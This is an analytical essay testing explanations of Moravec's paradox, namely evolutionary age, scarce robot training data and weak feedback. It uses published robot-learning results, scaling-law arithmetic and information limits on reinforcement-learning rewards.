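He answers that communication is old but selection on it was weak until human culture began to develop quickly. An animal gains little from communicating well if the others around it communicate badly. This is plausible for anything like conversation but less convincing for mating calls, since an animal that signals badly may never reproduce. The comparison is also a little odd, because sending a file quickly is very different from working out what somebody means.

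Human conversation is a better test, and the two versions of the theory disagree about it. In 1998, Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that rising computer power would flood. He put arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and social interaction on the highest peaks, along with locomotion and hand-eye coordination. Erdil instead counts language as a recent skill, and so an easier one for machines.

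Fluent chatbots came before autonomous robots, so Erdil's classification fits better. But he made it after the chatbots had arrived. Conversation involves a recent skill, language, and much older ones, such as judging what others want. The evolutionary explanation has no rule for deciding which should count for more, so a forecaster in 1998 could have used it to predict either result.

### Learning to walk and learning to see

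One forum reader thought walking seems easy only because nobody remembers learning it. That is consistent with Erdil's theory, in which the brain has to learn most of what it knows. Forgotten effort could explain why people were surprised that walking was hard for robots, but it doesn't explain why it was hard.

Erdil's figures suggest that learning to walk doesn't require much computation either. A year is about 3% of a billion seconds, so by his middle estimate, a child who walks at 12 months has used about 3 × 10²² operations, most of them for other things, including seeing and listening. Leading AI systems have used far more in training. Even with the forgotten effort included, the child learned to walk with little computation, as we would expect if evolution had given it a good learning algorithm or a head start. Having so much direct experience of its own body would also help.

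Computer vision is a more serious problem for the theory. Vision is very old and was under strong selection, and for decades people cited it as a standard example of Moravec's paradox. Then, in about 2012 and 2013, machines improved dramatically at recognising objects. Narayanan notes that researchers had worked out most of the scientific ideas behind this improvement by the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared. They lacked the computing power of graphics processors and the idea of using them for AI.

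Vision's evolutionary age was the same in 2013 as in 2003, so it can't explain why the breakthrough came when it did. Moravec's hardware estimates explain the timing better, because he had always expected machines to see once computers were fast enough. Erdil's theory is also consistent with the breakthrough, since it allows more data and computing to make up for a worse algorithm. But he doesn't say how much more a machine needs for a skill of a given age. Without that, we might infer from evolution that matching human vision would take a lot of data and computing, but not whether the breakthrough would come before or after one in a younger skill.

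Recognising objects is also only part of seeing. The models that Li and colleagues tested still did worse on abilities that appear early in childhood, such as keeping track of a hidden object, than on those that appear later. The breakthrough is therefore strong evidence against the idea that machines cannot learn old skills, but weaker evidence against the idea that those skills are harder for them to match.

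### Whether reasoning can stand alone

The objections so far concern skills that are supposed to be hard for machines. Narayanan's main objection, the dependence objection, concerns abstract reasoning, which is supposed to be easy. He suggests that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the older foundation of common sense. Programs like STRIPS reasoned well in closed settings, where people had specified all the rules, but failed quickly on real problems. He says IBM's Watson had the same trouble when users took it beyond the narrow demonstrations in which it excelled. Reasoning about open-ended problems requires common sense, which is itself on the paradox's list of skills that are hard for machines.

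Moravec gave the evolutionary explanation some of its best support. In the passage of *Mind Children* about the billion years of experience, he calls reasoning "effective only because it is supported by" much older sensorimotor knowledge. He also says in the book that novices can get by on conscious thought alone, while masters draw on the old, specialised parts of the brain, which he thought might have a million times the effective computing power of the conscious mind.

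In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec argued that deliberate reasoning draws on older abilities. People doing long division guess the next digit with a sense of proportion that their ancestors may have used to share out food. Their ability to see shapes and symmetries guides them through geometric proofs, and he thought creative work depends more on these deep processes than on any explicit procedure. He doubted that programs that started with reasoning could acquire such depth, and asked, "can pools be filled surface down?" He expected robots to develop roughly as animals had, from the abilities of a lizard to those of a mouse and then a monkey. Only the next generation would reason like people, using a model of the world that earlier robots had built through perception and action.

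So Moravec held that reasoning was easy for machines and also that human reasoning depends on the skills that are hardest for machines. These views are compatible if reasoning is easy for machines only after somebody has reduced the problem to clean symbols and fixed rules. But then a forecaster has to ask which older abilities people use in a kind of "abstract" work before concluding that it is recent and therefore easy. Erdil skips this step when he argues that humans are unlikely to have efficient algorithms for scientific reasoning, one of his reasons for expecting machines to automate parts of research early.

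One possible reply is that machines don't have to reason the way people do. Moravec gave examples. Herbert Gelernter's geometry program of 1963 couldn't see a diagram, but it matched a fairly good human geometer's visual intuition by searching widely and doing arithmetic on coordinates. Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second and didn't form abstract strategies. Both show that a machine can sometimes replace an old human ability with something different. But geometry and chess are closed domains, where Narayanan already accepts that reasoning can be easy for machines.

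Language models are a better test, because they learn mostly from text and deal with open-ended questions. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, observes that they write, code and reason well but remain physically incompetent, and asks whether this undermines the idea that intelligence needs a body. Their uneven ability at least counts against Moravec's prediction that robots would handle the physical world competently before they could reason like people.

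It counts less clearly against the dependence objection, because the models may have learned some of the older knowledge secondhand. People have written a great deal about cups that break when they fall, floors that are slippery when wet and friends who say one thing and mean another, and a model can learn much of this from text alone. If language models acquired their common sense this way, reasoning may still depend on older knowledge, but machines can get that knowledge from text wherever people have written enough of it down.

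## The explanation from scarce training data, tested on robots

According to the data explanation, household robots are clumsy because people have recorded far less of what they do with their hands than of what they think, and how long ago a skill evolved doesn't matter. Robots are a good test of this because several companies have recently collected far more recordings of hands at work than anyone had before.

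### How error falls as data grows

In many kinds of machine learning, a model's error falls in a regular way as developers add training examples. A common formula for this is

L(D) = E + (K/D)^α

D is the amount of training data, and L(D) is the error on examples the model hasn't seen. E is the error that would remain with unlimited data, perhaps because two people would move their hands differently in the same situation. More data can remove the rest. K depends on the learner and the task, and a learner with a high K needs a lot of data. The exponent α determines how quickly the removable error falls as D grows.

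With an exponent of 0.3, ten times as much data almost exactly halves the removable error, because it divides that error by 10^0.3. (DeepMind researchers got an exponent of about 0.28 when they fitted a formula of this kind to language models in 2022.) Suppose a robot trained on 1,000 hours of examples has an error of 10, of which 2 is permanent. The removable 8 would fall to 4 at 10,000 hours, to 2 at 100,000 and to 1 at a million. The last 900,000 hours would therefore remove only a quarter as much error as the first 9,000 extra hours.

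With a lower exponent, reducing error takes much more data. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times the data removes only about a fifth of the removable error, and halving that error takes roughly a thousand times the data.

Robot data seems to follow the same kind of curve. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a November 2025 post by the robotics company Generalist AI, describes models pretrained on different amounts of recorded movement. The company then gave each model the same further training on 16 sets of tasks and measured how far the model's predicted movements were from the real ones. A version of the formula without E predicted this error well. Generalist AI didn't publish the exponent, so outsiders can't work out how much data a given improvement would require.

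More data also helped only if the model was large enough. Models with a billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with six or seven billion kept getting better. Generalist AI notes that researchers had seen language models stall like this only at around ten million parameters. It connects the difference to Moravec's paradox, since physical skill may need more computing than abstract reasoning. That is possible, but the models differ in design and in the kind of data they use, so the comparison is weak evidence about the skills themselves.

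### What a child needs

A shortage of examples is a problem only for a learner that needs many. Babies start reaching for things at about four or five months, and by their first birthday most can pick up a crumb between finger and thumb. A one-year-old has been awake for roughly 4,000 hours and has spent only some of them handling things. Generalist AI trained GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of data, nearly 70 times the child's total waking hours.

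So the data explanation also has to assume that machines have low sample efficiency, meaning they improve little with each example. In the formula, a machine can do badly because D is small or because K is large. Erdil's claim that evolution gave the brain better learning algorithms implies that K is much smaller for people than for machines, at least in old and valuable skills. If a child's K for grasping were a thousandth of a robot's, and the exponent were the same, the robot would need a thousand times as many hours of data to do equally well. Evolution could then explain why people need so little data, and the supply of recordings would determine whether machines could catch up.

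The two explanations still predict different orders in which machines will master skills. If the supply of data varies more between skills than K does, machines should first master the skills with the most recordings, however old those skills are. If K varies more, machines should master old skills last, even those with plentiful recordings.

The comparison with a baby is also not quite fair. A baby feels what she touches, chooses what to do next and sees the result. Most of the robot recordings contain only what somebody else did. Some of that factor of 70 may therefore come from poorer recordings rather than poorer learning.

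### Object recognition in 2012

Object recognition is a useful early test because the skill is ancient and the supply of examples changed quickly. In the early 2000s, researchers often worked with collections of a few thousand labelled photographs. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues then built ImageNet by having online workers label millions of photographs from the web. From 2010, an annual contest used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories. A program had five guesses at what each new photograph showed and made an error if all five were wrong.

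The best entries in 2010 and 2011 had error rates above 25%. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. They had trained it for five or six days on two graphics chips made for video games.

Machines therefore made rapid progress at a very old skill once they had enough examples and enough computing power. The examples weren't enough by themselves, because contestants in 2010 and 2011 had just as many and did much worse with older methods. But the network would probably have failed without them, because it had 60 million parameters and would mostly have memorised a set of a few thousand photographs. Even with 1.2 million, its makers added cropped and mirrored copies to reduce memorisation.

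The network still learned much less efficiently than a child. It saw about 1,200 photographs in each category, while a child can often recognise a new animal after seeing one or two pictures. The inefficiency didn't matter much in this contest, because millions of people had already put photographs on the web, and the photographs only needed labels.

### The 100,000-year data gap

In *How to Train Your Robot* (2026), the writer Brian Potter cites Epoch AI's estimate that the world has around 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text, and says there is no equivalent stock of data for robots. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to quantify the difference in an August 2025 editorial for *Science Robotics*.

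Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, writes that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train large models that handle both. LeCun's estimate for text alone is of the same order and works out at about 57,000 years for someone who reads day and night. Robots need video together with the commands that moved the robot. The largest such dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of it, which researchers had collected in a little under a year. At that rate, he concluded, a robot with as much data as ChatGPT would be ready in 100,000 years.

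The calculation doesn't establish that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. An hour of reading and an hour of folding towels contain very different information, and children manage with far less of either. The calculation also assumes that the rate of collection stays the same. By November 2025, Generalist AI was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, or about 59 years of recordings every year. At that rate, the gap would close in about 1,700 years. If that rate doubled every year, the gap would close in about 11 years.

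Goldberg accepts that large amounts of data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he disagrees with people who expect them soon. The Robot Report names Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, among those who think humanoid robots could perform surgery or replace factory workers within a few years.

### Why the usual sources fall short

Teleoperation gives the most suitable data. A person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. A model then learns to predict the next movement from the images, much as a language model predicts the next word. Because the recording comes from the robot itself, the model learns only from movements the robot can make.

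But an hour of this data takes an hour of a person's time and an hour of a robot's. Potter adds that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work clumsy, and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful. The recordings also tend to cover few tasks and rooms, because moving a robot to a new kitchen is a lot of work.

Simulation can produce data much faster, but it is unreliable for handling objects. Goldberg explains that the result of a grasp depends on tiny changes in shape and on friction, which varies with microscopic features of the surface. These are very hard to measure and model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a real glass of water, even if it performed well in simulation.

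Internet video is an abundant potential source of training data, but it doesn't record movements in a form that a robot could copy. YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video, a good part of which shows people cooking, stacking things and folding laundry. Software has to work out the three-dimensional path of each finger from a flat picture, and Goldberg considers the results too imprecise for robot learning. The picture also doesn't show how hard the fingers press.

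Goldberg suggests collecting data from robots that are already doing paid work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years as its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. This is far more than the one year in his calculation, but it covers one kind of task in one kind of place. He doesn't count it as closing the gap, because sorting packages teaches a robot very little about handling shirts.

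### Handheld grippers

Developers have since found a cheaper method, recording people directly. In one version, a person works with a handheld gripper like the one on a robot's arm, while cameras on the gripper record what it does. Nobody has to bring a robot to the kitchen or the factory. Because the two grippers are similar, the recorded movements are much closer to the robot's own than those in ordinary video.

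Most results from this kind of data come from the companies that make the robots or the models. They choose the tasks, run the trials and decide what to publish. For some models, outsiders can't repeat the tests. According to gmagazine, Dyna Robotics supplies its DYNA-2 model only as part of its own robot systems and hasn't announced a public release of the parameters.

The Chinese company Xiaomi has published one of the clearest tests. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers. To test the effect of data quantity, the researchers used only about 20,000 of those hours because of computing costs. They pretrained copies of the model on different shares of this smaller set and gave another copy none of the movement data. They then gave every copy the same further training on robots and tested it in places it hadn't seen,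 on four tasks that included putting away shoes and tidying a sofa.

| Hours of gripper recordings | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 74% |
| 2,500 | 53% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 31% |
| 20,000 | 75% | 25% |

The design is good because only the amount of pretraining data changed. The Decoder's article *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models* reports the rise to 75% alongside the figure of 100,000 hours but doesn't mention that the comparison stopped at 20,000 hours, which makes the result look slightly different.

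These failure rates match an exponent of 0.3. Eight times the data should multiply the failure rate by 8^−0.3, or 0.54, and it did fall from 47% to 25%. The last doubling also fits. The match may be luck, because failure rates don't have to follow the same formula as prediction errors and there were only four tasks.

Still, if failures kept falling along this curve, reducing them from 25% to 1% would take about 46,000 times as much data, or roughly 100,000 years of recordings. The match with Goldberg's figure is a coincidence, and an extrapolation that long is unreliable. But it suggests that pretraining data alone would be a very slow way to turn a robot that usually succeeds into one that almost always does.

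The tests also don't show how far the skill extends. The rooms and objects were new, but the four tasks had appeared in the robot training. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* had the highest average success rate of the models compared, at 14%. The Decoder describes a related dispute over π0.7, a model from Physical Intelligence. The company said the model could generalise, while critics suspected that it was recalling similar examples from training. As datasets grow, it becomes harder to find a task that was certainly absent from a model's training.

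### From 64% to 99%

The highest success rates come from Generalist AI, which pretrains its models on data from devices that people wear as they work. GEN-0 was pretrained on 270,000 hours of this data, and GEN-1, released in April 2026, on over 500,000. The company compared both models on three tasks with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
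| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence for the data explanation, because pretraining was the main difference between the two versions. The rise from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret. The data slightly less than doubled, which with an exponent of 0.3 would have cut the failure rate from 36% to about 30%, but the rate fell to 1%. Generalist AI says it also changed how it pretrained the model, let the model learn from its own attempts, added guidance from people and changed how the model runs. Those changes probably account for most of the improvement.

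GEN-1 was also trained for known tasks, with about an hour of robot data for each. In a separate demonstration, it folded T-shirts 86 times in a row without help. The Xiaomi model had to work in rooms it had never seen. The results suggest that a robot can become very reliable at a particular job with far less data than it would need to be reliable everywhere. Generalist AI acknowledges that some of the tasks it tried didn't reach 99% success.

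### Video of people at work

The largest datasets now consist mostly of video from cameras that people wear on their heads. Nvidia used such video for GR00T 2, which it presented in November 2026. GR00T 2 is a world-action model, which means it predicts what the next few seconds of video will show and, at the same time, the movements that would bring this about. In principle, it can learn from video of a person even if the person's movements are only roughly known, because it also has to learn how objects behave when handled.

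Docca's *Practice Makes Precise* (2026), on Nvidia's blog, reports the company's test of GR00T 2 on 50 tasks. The robot completed 40 of the tasks at least once without any demonstrations. Its average success rate was 71% with one demonstration of each task and 95% with five. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) adds that the average success rate without demonstrations was 40%, and that five demonstrations amounted to less than three minutes of robot data.

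Nvidia picked the 50 tasks from those on which the model had already exceeded 80% after five demonstrations, according to Infobae, which cites TechRepublic. This makes the 95% less impressive, because the average after five demonstrations was bound to be high. The lower figures may be inflated too, since tasks that a model learns well from five demonstrations are probably also ones it does better with none.

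*Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, describes a separate test of the effect of the human video, with 72 tasks for a robot called Dexter. Success on the real robot rose from 50% when Nvidia used none of the video to 70% when it used all of it. In a video simulation, success rose from 64% to 77%. The improvement is substantial, but it took an enormous amount of video, about 400,000 hours.

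Other developers report gains from smaller datasets. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a model pretrained only on human data, using 50,000 hours of video matched to hand movements. After further training on robots, the model succeeded more often than a version without this pretraining, especially when the scene looked different from the training data.

*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an academic study, gives a less encouraging picture of what video can teach. The researchers varied the amount of human video from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours, while keeping the robot data and the amount of training fixed. They tested a world-action model and a model built on a system that connects pictures with language, measuring how well each predicted robots' movements in recordings it hadn't seen.

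A hundred times more human video reduced the error in wrist position by 19 to 20% for a real two-handed robot and by 10 to 15% for a simulated one. With an exponent of 0.3, a hundredfold increase should remove three-quarters of the removable error. Either the exponent here was much lower, or human video could remove only a small part of the robot's error. More video did not consistently improve results for finger positions or wrist rotation.

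Yuan and colleagues suggest two causes: the difference between human and robot hands, and mistakes in the software that tracks people's fingers. Both would matter more for a pinch than for moving an arm across a table. Goldberg had warned about the same imprecision. Nvidia is more optimistic. It claimed a "dexterity scaling law", in which more video predictably improves dexterity, for GR00T N1.7, an earlier model trained on more than 20,000 hours of human video. That dataset was over ten times larger than the one Yuan and colleagues used, so both findings could be right, but only the academic study held everything else fixed.

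The kind of video mattered as well as the amount. When Yuan and colleagues shortened the descriptions to a verb and a noun, predictions got worse. Predictions were also much worse with video from a single collection than with about the same amount from several, although the researchers say the robot training also differed in this comparison.

The study checked whether better predictions led to better performance in simulated kitchens. The two models succeeded in 44% and 45% of attempts with all the video, and in 38% and 40% with 1% of it. That is only 13 or 14 more successes in 240 attempts for each model, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

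### Goldberg's calculation a year later

Goldberg's calculation can be redone for GR00T 2. According to Infobae, the model's training data consists of 402,730 hours of head-camera video, 10,184 hours from handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. The total is 436,414 hours, or about 50 years at 8,766 hours a year, and teleoperation accounts for less than three of those years.

| Data | Hours | Years without breaks |
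|---|---|---|
| Text and images for large models (Goldberg) | | 100,000 |
| GEN-1, devices worn by people | 500,000 | 57 |
| GR00T 2, all data | 436,414 | 50 |
| GEN-0, devices worn by people | 270,000 | 31 |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, handheld grippers | 100,000 | 11 |
| GR00T 2, teleoperation only | 23,500 | 2.7 |
| Largest robot dataset in 2025 (Goldberg) | | 1 |

By Goldberg's definition, only the teleoperated hours count, because only they pair video with commands to a robot. The largest figure has then risen from one year to about three, and the gap has hardly changed. If recordings of people also count, the gap has shrunk from a factor of 100,000 to about 2,000.

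It isn't obvious which figure to use. Recordings made without a robot can be very useful, as the results from GEN-1 and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* show, so leaving them all out would be too strict. But counting every hour equally would be too generous, because the results for fingers show that an hour of video isn't worth an hour of teleoperation for every part of the skill. A sensible figure would weight each kind of recording by how much it improves a robot, but nobody has published such weights.

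### More hours than a person has

Someone who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for about 175,000 hours by the age of 30, and GEN-1 trained on nearly three times as many. Erdil had argued that machines can get as much data as a person for most tasks. Handling objects was the obvious exception, but it no longer is if data is measured in hours.

Robots remain far less capable with their hands than a 30-year-old person. Infobae reports that GR00T 2 sometimes fails to detect that a screw is only half turned, and that a humanoid robot using it succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts to wipe up a spill with a towel under its foot. If hours were all that mattered, this would be strong evidence that the brain learns more efficiently, as Erdil believes.

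But the recordings lack much of the information a person gets. GR00T 2 doesn't process touch directly, so it has to rely on camera images to detect whether a screw is tight. Its training videos also mostly show someone else's hands doing the work. A defender of the data explanation can reasonably say that robots still have few *suitable* examples, even with half a million hours.

That reply could also make the explanation impossible to refute. Whenever a robot failed after a lot of training, defenders of the explanation could say that the examples were the wrong kind. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance which examples are suitable, such as recordings of contact forces from many different places. If robots trained on several lifetimes of such recordings were still clumsy, that would count strongly against the data explanation. No company has published such a test.

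Sample efficiency also seems to improve with training. GR00T 2 needed a few minutes of data to learn a new task. Generalist AI says that in some tests GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task-specific data. Similarly, adults learn to use a new tin opener quickly because they have opened many things before. Some of the human advantage on a new task may therefore come from earlier practice, which machines can also acquire. Earlier practice doesn't explain the one-year-old's skills, since the child has had only about 4,000 waking hours of it.

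### Walking and manipulation

The best way to separate the evolutionary explanation from the data explanation is to compare two old skills with very different supplies of data. Walking and fine manipulation nearly meet this condition. Vertebrates have walked on land for well over 300 million years, while the grasping hands of primates are perhaps 60 million years old. If older skills were harder for machines, robots should have learned to use their hands before they learned to walk.

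Robots learned to walk before they learned to handle objects. Goldberg notes that simulated data works well for teaching robots to fly, walk and even do backflips, but that simulation remains unreliable for manipulation. Docca likewise describes simulation as the long-standing way to teach robots to walk, and says that researchers are only now moving on to finer tasks such as aligning gears and connecting cables.

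Walking is easier to simulate because it involves fewer and simpler contacts. A foot meets the ground, pushes and leaves again, and a robot that lands slightly wrong can often correct itself on the next step. Developers can run thousands of simulated robots at once. At normal speed, 4,000 of them would collect 4,000 hours of experience every hour, about as many as a child has spent awake by her first birthday. One teleoperated robot would need more than five months of continuous work to collect as much.

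This order fits the data explanation much better than it fits an explanation based on age alone. It is still compatible with Erdil's version of the evolutionary explanation, in which age is only one factor. Both skills were valuable to our ancestors, so he could rate them as about equally hard. His theory would then be consistent with the order, but the supply of data would explain it.

Four-legged robots became reliable before two-legged ones, even though the four-legged gait is older. This weakens another possible defence of the evolutionary explanation, which is that human walking could count as a recent skill because our ancestors began walking on two legs only several million years ago.

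A more serious objection is that walking may be a simpler problem. A four-legged robot typically has 12 motors, while a humanlike hand can have 20, not counting the arm. Engineers also made robots walk without any training data. Honda's ASIMO walked in 2000 under a controller designed by hand from the physics of balance. So the supply of examples can't be the whole reason that walking came first. A fairly simple physical model describes walking well, which lets engineers both write a controller directly and generate good data in a simulator.

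A cleaner test would keep the skill the same and change only the simulator. Docca says that Nvidia's latest tools can model cables, cloth and hands with many joints. If robots quickly get better at tasks involving these once simulators model contact accurately, that will support the data explanation, since the skills' evolutionary age will not have changed. If robots remain clumsy despite accurate simulators and plenty of simulated practice, the brain's learning algorithm will look more important.

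Neither result would show whether robots had lacked examples or feedback. A simulator that records every step a robot takes also records every fall, so it supplies both.

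## The explanation from weak feedback

Developers mainly need a simulator for its recordings of movement if the data explanation is right, but for its scores if the feedback explanation is right. A system that gets a reliable score for each attempt can produce its own examples, so it has much less need for examples from people.

### How a score changes a model

Suppose a language model writes eight solutions to a programming problem. Two pass the tests and score 1, while six fail and score 0, so the average is 0.25. A simplified version of GRPO, a widely used training method, weights each solution by how far its score is from that average. The two that passed are 0.75 above it, so training makes every token in them more probable. The six that failed are 0.25 below it, so training makes their tokens slightly less probable.

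The score doesn't show which part of a solution was good. A program that passes may include a pointless step, and training reinforces that step along with the rest. The useful parts stand out only over many attempts, because they appear more often in solutions that pass. If all eight solutions fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

According to *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on how AI companies teach models particular skills, a model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

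### Delay, cost, noise and sparseness

Developers can partly make up for slow scores by running many attempts at once. A developer who waits a day for each result but runs 10,000 attempts side by side still gets 10,000 results a day. However, the model can use those results to improve its next attempts only once a day, or 365 times a year. Language models also learn poorly from attempts made by older versions of themselves. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) contrasts them with earlier game-playing systems, which could learn from stored attempts of almost any age. Scores for research ideas often take months to arrive, and by then the model has changed, so the scored attempts come from an older version.

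The effort each attempt takes limits the number of attempts, even when the result is immediate. Anyone can see in a second whether a robot has loaded a dishwasher, but somebody has to take the dishes out again before the next attempt. A computer can run a unit test a million times without anyone having to reset it by hand.

Noise means that some scores are wrong, and it is especially harmful when success is rare. Suppose a model solves 1% of the problems it tries, and the verifier passes every correct solution but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the 10 correct ones pass, but so do about 50 of the 990 wrong ones. About five-sixths of the attempts that training rewards are failures, and the model may learn to repeat whatever made them pass.

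Feedback is sparse when a model gets few scores for a lot of work. A model may spend hours on a program and receive a single pass or fail at the end. It helps to give partial credit, for example by counting how many of 40 tests the program passes. A continuous measure such as running time also helps, because it can rank two programs that both pass.

### At most one bit per attempt

Information theory gives an upper limit on what a pass or fail can teach. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model succeeds with probability p, the score for one attempt carries on average at most

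H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

At a success rate of 50%, this comes to exactly 1 bit. At 1% it is only about 0.08 bits, because failures are expected and successes, which are more informative, are rare.

| Success rate | Most bits per attempt | Attempts needed for 1,000 bits, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2,100 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12,400 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 88,000 |

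The formula is symmetrical, so a model that succeeds 99% of the time also gets only 0.08 bits per attempt. Noise lowers the limit further. At a 50% success rate, a verifier that gets one score in ten wrong at random conveys at most 0.53 bits, and one that gets four in ten wrong conveys 0.03.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord compares this with pretraining. A model can learn up to about 16 bits from each token of text at the start of pretraining, and perhaps 3 bits for most of it. A model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before it gets a pass or fail receives at most 1 bit, while pretraining on the same number of tokens would offer about 30,000. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, Ord guesses that an attempt uses about a million tokens, which makes the ratio roughly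 three million to one.

Yet reinforcement learning works. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that the method can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand training steps, sometimes with large gains after ten. The essay's explanation, which it describes as speculative, is that most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with any given task, while the result of an attempt at that task is always relevant. Ord similarly concedes that the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little.

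As evidence, the essay points out that developers can also train a model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token. This supplies far more bits of information than a pass or fail, but it works less well than reinforcement learning. The comparison is imperfect because reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts, which imitation leaves out.

The limit still matters when a model starts far from success. A model that never succeeds gets no information, since H(0) = 0, so developers first train it on recorded examples until it succeeds some of the time. Nobody has trained a system to factor very large numbers, for example, even though a computer can check a proposed pair of factors almost instantly and without error by multiplying them. A random guess is practically never right, and a near miss earns no partial credit.

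### Why one result per game was enough for Go

Go also gives a single result after a long series of moves. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that began with random moves and studied no human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*. That is about 19 games every second. Silver and colleagues reported that it then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion.

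Even at one bit per game, 4.9 million games could supply 4.9 million bits. Playing against itself kept the program close to that maximum, because an opponent of equal strength wins about half the time. The program also learned from every position in a game. It searched ahead before each move, and training adjusted its network to predict the moves the search had chosen.

None of this would have helped if the games had been slow or expensive. If each game had taken a day on a single physical board, the same 4.9 million games, with the same number of moves and the same results, would have taken more than 13,000 years. The number of attempts a system can make in a day therefore matters more than the length of each attempt, and long attempts are a problem mainly because they reduce that number.

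### The case for verifiability

Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the best-known general statement of the view in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* in 2025. Wei begins with tasks that are much easier to check than to do, such as a sudoku, which takes a while to solve but a moment to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Some ideas are harder to check than to propose. Proposing a diet of only bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but testing it would take years.

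Wei's "verifier's law" holds that how easily developers can train AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many can be checked at once, the check closely tracks quality, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. People can create some of these conditions in advance by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. This takes effort once, and afterwards anyone can check thousands of solutions.

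Wei supports the law by noting that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that systems have so far solved most of them. But he says that nearly every popular benchmark of the past ten years meets the first four conditions. That leaves almost no hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, so we can't tell from this record how much verifiability mattered. The lists of memorable examples behind the popular form of Moravec's paradox have the same weakness.

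The law offers a different explanation of what Moravec saw. Wei thinks progress has been much quicker in the digital world than in the physical world because digital iteration is fast. On this view, grasping a cup is hard for machines because each attempt takes a real robot several seconds and a person has to put the cup back. How long ago the skill evolved is irrelevant.

In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, says a system can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. Earlier computers automated tasks whose steps a programmer could specify, such as bookkeeping, while current AI automates tasks whose results a program can verify. For other tasks, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skills learned elsewhere carry over. In a later talk, which Dubach summarises in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy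 says he expects nearly everything to be automated eventually, with verifiability mainly determining the order.

Models learned to write fluent prose mostly by predicting text people had written, even though no verifier scores fluency. Weak feedback alone therefore doesn't make a skill hard for machines if people have left enough records of it. The feedback explanation is most useful where records are scarce or where a system has to outperform the people who made them.

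David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, are mainly interested in AI that does better than people. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that systems trained on human records are approaching the limit of what those records contain. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more, using a proof checker to verify its work.

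Silver and Sutton also distinguish rewards based on human prejudgement, such as an expert's verdict on a cake recipe after reading it, from grounded rewards, such as people's reports of how the baked cake tastes. A system trained on prejudgement can't discover recipes that the expert wrongly dismisses. They expect grounded rewards to be plentiful because so much in the world can be measured, including exam results, crop yields and energy use.

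But a measurable quantity can still be a poor source of feedback. One of their examples is a science agent that tries to reduce global warming, with a reward based on measured carbon dioxide levels. Those levels are objective, but they take years to respond and depend on many things besides the agent's actions, and nobody can reset the planet to try again. Their example of a stronger material is more convincing, because a simulator can estimate the material's strength in a reasonable time.

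In his essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan contrasts chess with law and suggests that the factors that limit machine reasoning limit human reasoning too, and that biology has nothing to do with it. If so, people should often also be bad at the skills that machines learn poorly for lack of feedback. Stock-picking fits this prediction well. Grasping cups doesn't, because people learn to do it extremely well from attempts that are just as slow as a robot's. Explaining that difference also requires Erdil's claim that the brain is more efficient, or the years of touch that a child accumulates.

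### Tasks with a fixed score

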